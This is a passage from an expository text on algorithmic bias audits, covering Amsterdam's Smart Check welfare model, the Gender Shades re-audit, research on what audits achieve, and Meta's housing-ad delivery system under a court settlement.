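Chance may have contributed to the difference. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but the gap of 2.2 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3 points. If the rates were 30% and 36.6%, the rate for women would still be 22% higher, but chance would be an unlikely explanation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing. That would have helped to show whether the difference was due to chance, but it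 would also have exposed more applicants to a model that might be discriminating against them.

### What the welfare recipients' council said

In autumn 2021, the city had presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives of recipients. The city used fewer variables and left out age because of the members' comments, but they still opposed the project. In March 2022, two months before the city's first bias results, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

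At that rate, about 48 of the 1,600 applications in the pilot would have been fraudulent. The city could reply that Smart Check looked for serious errors of any kind, which are more common than fraud, but screening everyone still has to be worth the harm to people who have done nothing wrong.

De Koning doubted that the council would ever have approved of Smart Check and thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. He may be right that no test result would have changed the members' minds. But people can reasonably oppose a system on principle and still give useful advice about it, as the council did when it suggested changes that the city adopted.

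Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, said the risk of a discriminatory computer system was another reason the council had opposed the pilot, and that it had always considered the existing process discriminatory too. The council did no statistical tests and did not base its objection on any.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, raised both kinds of objection before the pilot. He warned that reweighting the data by nationality could leave groups such as migrant women worse off than the overall figures suggested. He also questioned whether a government should use people's past behaviour to judge what they might do.

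### What journalists found in the city's data

Lighthouse Reports investigated Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave them the model and its documentation, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. So the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group.

With these totals the journalists could apply other definitions of fairness to the first version of the model:

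| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Of all applicants, share flagged | 53% | 35% |
| Of all applicants, share wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 18% | 14% |
| Of applicants who did not need investigating, share flagged | 44% | 26% |
| Of flagged applicants, share wrongly flagged | 33% | 40% |

The third row matters most to an honest applicant, and it shows a much larger gap than the city's measure. A non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating was 70% more likely to be flagged than a similar Dutch applicant. But by the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about COMPAS because of the same conflict between measures.

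The measures disagree because about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants were labelled in the data as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones (percentages inferred from the table). The city admitted that these labels were open to subjective judgement. If caseworkers were quicker to label non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, some of the model's apparent successes were mistakes.

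The journalists also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, and that the reweighting had made this worse for full-time parents. The city said its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. It had the data and the means to run the journalists' test, so it could have found the problem itself.

This arrangement required the journalists to trust the officials who ran the tests. They saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report, though the overall findings were the same.

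### Is it biased, and should anyone be doing it?

An auditor can measure a model's bias without asking whether anyone should use the model at all. The people who examined these two systems divided the questions differently:

| | Is the system biased? | Should anyone use it for this purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| **Twitter users** | tested it, mainly for race | objected to having no control over the crop |
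| **Twitter's researchers** | measured gaps by race and gender | concluded that people should choose how to crop their pictures |
| **Bounty entrants** | tested age, disability, script and more | not part of the contest |
| **Amsterdam's officials** | tested and corrected the model | believed it was justified if it was fair and worked well |
| **Participation Council** | feared bias but ran no tests | said the city should stop |
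| **Journalists** | added other measures and tested parents | reported the debate |

The two questions can have different answers. Yee and colleagues argued that automatic cropping would still be a problem even if it chose every group equally often, because it denies people the choice of how they appear. Equal error rates would not have satisfied the Participation Council either. But stopping an algorithm doesn't remove bias if the people who take over are biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, made this point about the city's return to caseworkers.

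The council's view seems to be common among people on benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which even a hypothetical right of appeal barely increased recipients' trust in AI for welfare decisions and did not change their basic opposition to it. Their opposition doesn't prove that such systems are wrong, but it is a reason to ask recipients before building one, while their answer can still affect whether the project goes ahead.

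### How far two cases can carry the pattern

The cases suggest that different auditors tend to contribute different things. Providers' own staff are well placed to measure the size of a problem and look for its cause, because they have the data and can experiment with the model. Outsiders bring a wider range of experience and find failures that nobody at the provider suspected. Affected people question the purpose of the system, since they bear the risks and have less reason to take the project for granted. These reasons probably apply to audits of other systems too.

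Each part of this pattern has exceptions. Kulynych isolated the effect of facial features more cleanly than Twitter's own researchers had, and Twitter's researchers made the fullest argument against automatic cropping. Neither provider found a definite cause for the bias in its system. Amsterdam's staff never explained why the bias reversed, and Twitter's explanation of the racial gap remained tentative.

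The outsiders also had the advantage of building on earlier audits. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) asked for harms beyond those the company had already identified, so entrants had reason to look at age or disability instead of repeating the tests for race and gender. The journalists in Amsterdam likewise started with the city's own reports. Both groups might have found less if they had gone first.

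Both providers were also unusually open. Most of the outside findings depended on code that Twitter had published or tests that Amsterdam agreed to run. Only the users' tests of 2020 show what people could discover without such help. If a provider were more secretive, outsiders might never learn enough to find the less obvious failures. These two cases also became well known because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often several audits of one system would agree that it works well.

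## Whether audited systems change

Twitter gave up its automatic cropper and Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, but most audits end less clearly. As Diakopoulos points out, an audit only produces information, and somebody else has to understand it and act on it. The possible outcomes vary a good deal, and Birhane and colleagues give examples of several:

- The provider changes the system, as three companies did after *Gender Shades*.
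- The provider withdraws it. The UK Home Office stopped using an algorithm that sorted visa applications after a campaign by Foxglove, a non-profit legal group.
- A rule changes. Google restricted the data that apps in its Play Store can use, and a study co-written by employees of large technology companies may have contributed.
- An authority imposes a penalty. The UK's data protection regulator, which carries out audits itself, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.
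- Nothing happens. Eticas reported no response from the Catalan authorities to its audit of RisCanvi, the prison risk score.

Some of these outcomes leave the fault in place. A company can pay a fine without changing the system, or release a new version that does better only on the auditor's test.

### When an audit deserves the credit

An audit caused a change if the provider would otherwise not have made it, or would have made it later. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the audit, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. The change should come after the provider learned of the findings, and it should address the fault the auditors reported. Statements by managers help, although a company may prefer to say it was already planning the change.

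Comparing an audited product with similar unaudited ones is more persuasive than looking at the audited product alone. Suppose an audited tool's error rate falls from 30% to 10% in a year, while an unaudited competitor's falls from 30% to 22%. The competitor improved by 8 percentage points without an audit, so we can attribute about 12 of the audited tool's 20 points to the audit. Researchers rarely have figures for both tools at both dates, because someone would have had to test the competitor at the start and keep the result private.

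### The 2019 re-audit of *Gender Shades*

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) provides some of the data needed for such a comparison. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the company behind Face++, all released new versions of their face-analysis software within seven months of the original audit, *Gender Shades*. In August 2018 the researchers ran the same photographs of parliamentarians through the new versions. They also tested software from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, which the original audit had not examined.

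| Error rate, 2017 → 2018 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% → 1.5% | 6.0% → 0.3% | 1.7% → 0.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 6.3% → 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% → 4.1% | 0.7% → 1.3% | 6.0% → 1.0% | 0.8% → 0.5% | 10.0% → 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% → 17.0% | 12.0% → 0.6% | 7.1% → 2.4% | 0.3% → 0.3% | 12.1% → 4.4% |
| Amazon (2018 only) | 31.4% | 1.3% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
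| Kairos (2018 only) | 22.5% | 1.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 6.6% |

Microsoft's software misclassified about 56 of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the test in 2017, and about four a year later. All three named companies improved most on darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted.

Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* did not name, could also have read the paper, but they did not have low error rates by August 2018. This suggests that the information alone was not enough to make companies act, and that being named mattered.

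But the researchers had no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% in 2017, it would have fallen by about 19 points, as much as Microsoft's did, without public criticism. If it had been 31%, Amazon would have made no progress. The comparison also depends mostly on Microsoft and Face++, since IBM's new rate of 17.0% was not far below Kairos's 22.5%.

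Buolamwini and Gebru did not pick the three companies at random, and companies update their software at different rates. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs to expect in another test. A second set of photographs, unknown to the companies, would have shown whether the software had improved more generally.

Even so, it would be an odd coincidence if three companies had all made their largest improvement on the same group within months of the audit. Public naming probably caused at least some of the change, but we can't tell from the re-audit how much.

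Companies later withdrew or restricted some of these products. In June 2020 IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. That same month, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and it later extended the ban indefinitely. In 2022 Microsoft said it would retire the feature that guessed a person's gender. These decisions are even harder to credit to *Gender Shades*. IBM and Amazon made theirs during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when many people were demanding limits on police technology.

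### Which audits have had an effect

The *Gender Shades* re-audit is unusual, because academics rarely go back to see what happened to a system they audited. Birhane and colleagues looked more broadly for the effects of audits. They collected 341 academic papers from computing conferences between 2018 and 2022 by reading through proceedings and searching for keywords. They also studied reports and web pages from auditors outside universities.

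They searched these documents and related news stories for consequences of each audit. Their standard was generous, since press coverage of a neglected harm could count as an effect.

| Auditor | Effects that Birhane and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Academics | often unclear; press coverage; occasionally a changed system |
| Journalists | action by regulators, lawsuits, changed systems |
| Civil society groups | lawsuits won, temporary bans, abolished systems |
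| Government bodies | fines, new standards |
| Law firms | reversals and forced disclosures, mostly by Foxglove |
| Consulting firms | some influence on policy, otherwise unclear |

Some researchers concluded that journalists' audits had the most impact. Civil society groups often got results by going to court. In Idaho, for example, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against an algorithm's cuts to assistance for people with developmental disabilities.

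Most of the academic papers examined a particular product, model or algorithm, and these rarely demanded a concrete change. Only 14% of their abstracts used the word "accountability". Audits of datasets sometimes led to a withdrawal, as with 80 Million Tiny Images, which was used to train image software. A small group of "ecosystem" audits examined the people and institutions around a system as well as its software. A third of their abstracts mentioned accountability, and they often ended with demands for new policies, though it is much less clear whether anyone met those demands.

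The ranking of auditors needs some caution. Outside universities, Birhane and colleagues chose prominent organisations, including two news outlets, six civil society groups and three consulting firms, so we can't tell how often a typical journalist's or consultant's audit succeeds. Consultants' results are also often private, so "unclear" may mean that a client fixed a problem and told nobody. One law firm, Luminos.Law, markets its work as "privileged and confidential".

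Birhane and colleagues put more weight on what an audit aims at, how specific it is and how the auditors communicate the results than on the type of auditor. An audit that names a company and asks for a particular change is harder to ignore than one that describes bias in general. Journalists tend to name companies and have readers, which may explain much of their success. Academics could name companies more often and reach more readers too.

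### How outside studies and a lawsuit changed Meta's housing ads

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an ad (targeting), and Facebook's software then picks which of those people see it (delivery). Either step can keep a housing ad from people of a particular race or sex.

ProPublica reported in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race, and the company faced complaints about discriminatory ads from then on, according to Reuters (2022). In a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, Facebook agreed to restrict targeting. For housing, job and credit ads, it replaced "Lookalike Audience", a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, with a version called "Special Ad Audience". Outside researchers tested the replacement and found it was still biased.

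Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues studied ad delivery by buying pairs of ads with the same targeting. They found that Facebook still showed the ads to audiences that differed by race and gender, so a landlord who wanted to reach everyone could unknowingly reach a skewed audience.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) investigated Facebook and charged it with discrimination, and the Department of Justice then took over the case. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued the company, by then renamed Meta, and announced a settlement the same day. The department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* sets out the terms. Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads by the end of the year and build a new delivery system that the Justice Department found adequate. Otherwise the settlement would end and the case would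 go to court.

Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. That sum is negligible for a company of its size, so the prospect of a trial was probably a much stronger reason to settle.

Accounts of what caused the change differ. Birhane and colleagues credit journalists with inspiring the settlement, while the department cites HUD's investigation. In a statement quoted in Search Engine Land's *HUD settlement changes the way Meta delivers housing ads*, Meta said it was acting partly on feedback from civil rights groups, policymakers and regulators. The academic study of ad delivery by Ali and colleagues can't have prompted HUD's charge, because it was posted in April 2019, a few days after HUD acted, but it may have strengthened the case. Outside studies very likely helped bring about the settlement, but nobody can say that any single one caused it.

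### How the new delivery system works

Meta's new Variance Reduction System compares two figures for each group. The eligible share is the group's share of all the ads that Meta showed, over the previous 30 days, to people who fit the advertiser's targeting. The delivered share is the group's share of the times that Meta showed this particular ad. The difference between them is called the variance:

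variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible share − delivered share|.

Suppose men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but 40% of an ad's showings go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%, so Meta would have to shift a tenth of the showings from women to men to eliminate it.

Ads compete in an automatic auction for each chance to appear on someone's screen. When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers an ad's bid for particular users to bring the shares closer together. Meta has no record of users' race, so it estimates the racial shares from surnames and postcodes.

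The settlement measures success by coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance stays under a limit. A consulting firm called Guidehouse checks the figures. Meta proposed and pays the firm, with the department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), dated 1 March, covers the last four months of 2023, and Guidehouse's October report covers May to August 2024. For ads that Meta showed more than 1,000 times, they give these figures:

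| Requirement | Target | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex at most 10% | 91.7% of ads | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex at most 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Variance by race at most 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Variance by race at most 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the separate targets for ads shown at least 300 times, in one case by only 1.2 percentage points.

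Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but the match is less significant because Guidehouse started from totals that Meta had supplied. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method, which estimates the eligible share from a sample of users, on artificial data. While examining the results, Meta discovered a fault that an outsider would have had almost no chance of finding. About 10% of its samples in late 2023 contained less than three-quarters of the users it had requested. By the summer of 2024, no more than 0.1% did. Guidehouse calculated that the fault had not been large enough to change its verdict.

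### What the compliance figures leave out

The settlement's targets cover a narrow part of the problem. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, identify three gaps:

- The variance counts showings, not people. If Meta shows an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance by sex is zero.
- Every ad counts equally, however many people see it. Meta could meet a target of 81% by fixing only the smallest ads. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, which the researchers used as a stand-in for housing ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings.
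- Meta can reduce the variance by "levelling down", which means showing an ad less often to the group that saw more of it without showing it more often to the other.

The researchers found no evidence that Meta was favouring small ads, but Guidehouse's checks would not necessarily have caught it.

Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system ignores disability, national origin and combinations of traits, such as race and sex together. Meta promised in *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (2022) to cover age as well, but the targets concern only sex and estimated race or ethnicity.

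Imana and colleagues then tested the system without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, spending $20 on each, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. None of the ads were actually for housing, because Meta can reject a housing ad that lacks the label. They were for other things, such as a hair product and golf.

Half of the pairs tested race, and in all 18 of these the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares. They estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads with the system on, which almost guarantees that those ads look close to the target. But the audiences clearly changed, so the system had some effect.

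Despite the improvement, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the system on, and advertisers paid 12% more for each person reached. These two figures largely reflect the same effect because the budget was fixed. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less. A more balanced audience for a housing ad does little for Black tenants if it results mainly from fewer white tenants seeing the ad.

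That cost may be avoidable. Imana and colleagues tried dividing an advertiser's budget between separate campaigns for different groups. *Into the Unknown* (2026) explains that advertisers can choose the split so that the combined audience meets their own standard of fairness. In the researchers' tests, the separate campaigns reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

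The most revealing test involved ads that the settlement didn't cover. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads in October 2023, as Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, announced. Imana and colleagues ran the same hair-product ad under different labels, each time to three audiences:

| Label on the ad | Share of showings that went to Black users |
|---|---|
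| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Meta's system brought the ad's audience much closer to the target where a court required the system, but had little effect where Meta had only promised it. This evidence comes from a single ad, but the company and the ad were the same in both cases, and the system was supposedly the same too.

Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. *Into the Unknown*, from the month before, describes the system as still running. Anyone with a modest advertising budget could repeat the paired test to check whether the system has weakened since.

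### Changes after cooperative and participatory audits

There is much less published evidence of change after cooperative audits. HireVue stopped analysing candidates' faces around the time of ORCAA's audit, but Birhane and colleagues note that the company announced changes only after a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. ORCAA may have advised the change during the audit, but the complaint is at least as good an explanation.

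Pymetrics passed its audit, so it had no failure to correct. The auditors did criticise how it filled in missing game scores, but the report was written at the end of the project, so it doesn't cover what the company did next. The later study of real applicants doesn't show this either, because it measured something else. METR has not checked the repairs that OpenAI says it made to its monitoring of AI agents.

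Cooperative audits may change more than this limited record shows, because a company that learns of a fault before releasing a product can fix it without the public knowing. Such fixes could be common, but a company that wants credit for them has to let someone report both the fault and the repair.

There is even less evidence on whether participatory audits change systems. The best-documented change is in Amsterdam, where the city used fewer variables after the Participation Council commented. The studies of SPARRA and the toxicity filter examined whether ordinary people could audit a system and didn't track what a provider did with the findings.

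Everyday audits by users look more successful, as when Booking.com changed its review scores, but a complaint is more likely to become well known if it gets results. The community-led work on Uber's pay has so far led to a dispute and a lawsuit, and the company has not said it will change its pricing.

### Cooperation, publicity and legal force

Supporters of cooperative audits argue that faults are more likely to be fixed when the people who can fix them take part. Engineers can ask the auditors questions, work with them to find the cause, and correct a fault before it hurts anyone. The repair to Meta's sampling shows that this can work even when a court has forced the company to cooperate.

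Companies that volunteer for an audit may already be willing to fix faults, so if they fix more than other companies do, the audit may not be the reason. Insiders can also fail to persuade their managers. Birhane and colleagues warn that internal auditors, including hired firms, may face retaliation or pressure to narrow their questions until the answers mean little.

The rival view is that providers change when they are embarrassed or legally obliged to. The *Gender Shades* re-audit supports the role of embarrassment, because the companies improved quickly even though the researchers had no inside access or legal power. But publicity often fails. After years of published tests by NATO's researchers, social media platforms still left most of the reported fake accounts in place. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS was at least as famous as *Gender Shades*, but the developer, Northpointe,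 responded by defending its scores.

Publicity probably works best when everyone agrees on the standard and the repair also benefits the company. Both conditions held for the companies in *Gender Shades*, since nobody defended misclassifying darker-skinned women and a more accurate product was better to sell. Northpointe, by contrast, rejected its critics' definition of fairness, and removing fake accounts takes effort that may bring a platform no extra income.

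Legal force matters more when the provider has to give something up to make the repair. The best evidence from AI systems is Meta's different treatment of housing and job ads. Similarly, in Gujarat, the plants that the regulator was most likely to punish cut their pollution the most.

Access to evidence also seems to matter in court cases over housing algorithms. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies such cases by how much access the claimants had. Tenants who sued SafeRent, which scores rental applicants, had full access and won $2.275 million and a change to the algorithm. Claimants against the property companies Redfin and Zillow had no access, and their claims failed. Access may not explain the whole difference, though, because judges tend to dismiss weak cases before the company has to hand over evidence.

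The effect of a legal duty also depends on its wording and enforcement. New York's hiring law requires employers to publish audits, but investigators found few that did. Meta met every target in the two periods above while its system reached fewer people. A provider under legal pressure has a reason to meet the stated target as cheaply as it can, so a badly chosen target can produce a change that helps almost nobody.

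These explanations are hard to separate because they usually apply together. Outsiders exposed the problem with Meta's ads, a government department sued, and the company then had to work with a reviewer. Twitter's researchers had full access when they studied its image-cropping algorithm, but they did so only after users had complained in public.

Researchers could run an experiment to separate the effect of publicity from that of private persuasion. They could test twenty similar products, such as CV-screening tools, and send each company its own results. They would then publish the names and scores of ten companies chosen at random, and retest all twenty products six months later on new data. If the named companies improved more, publicity would be the likely reason. The researchers would have to keep quiet for half a year about ten products that might be harming people, so they should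 decide in advance how bad a result must be for them to publish it immediately.
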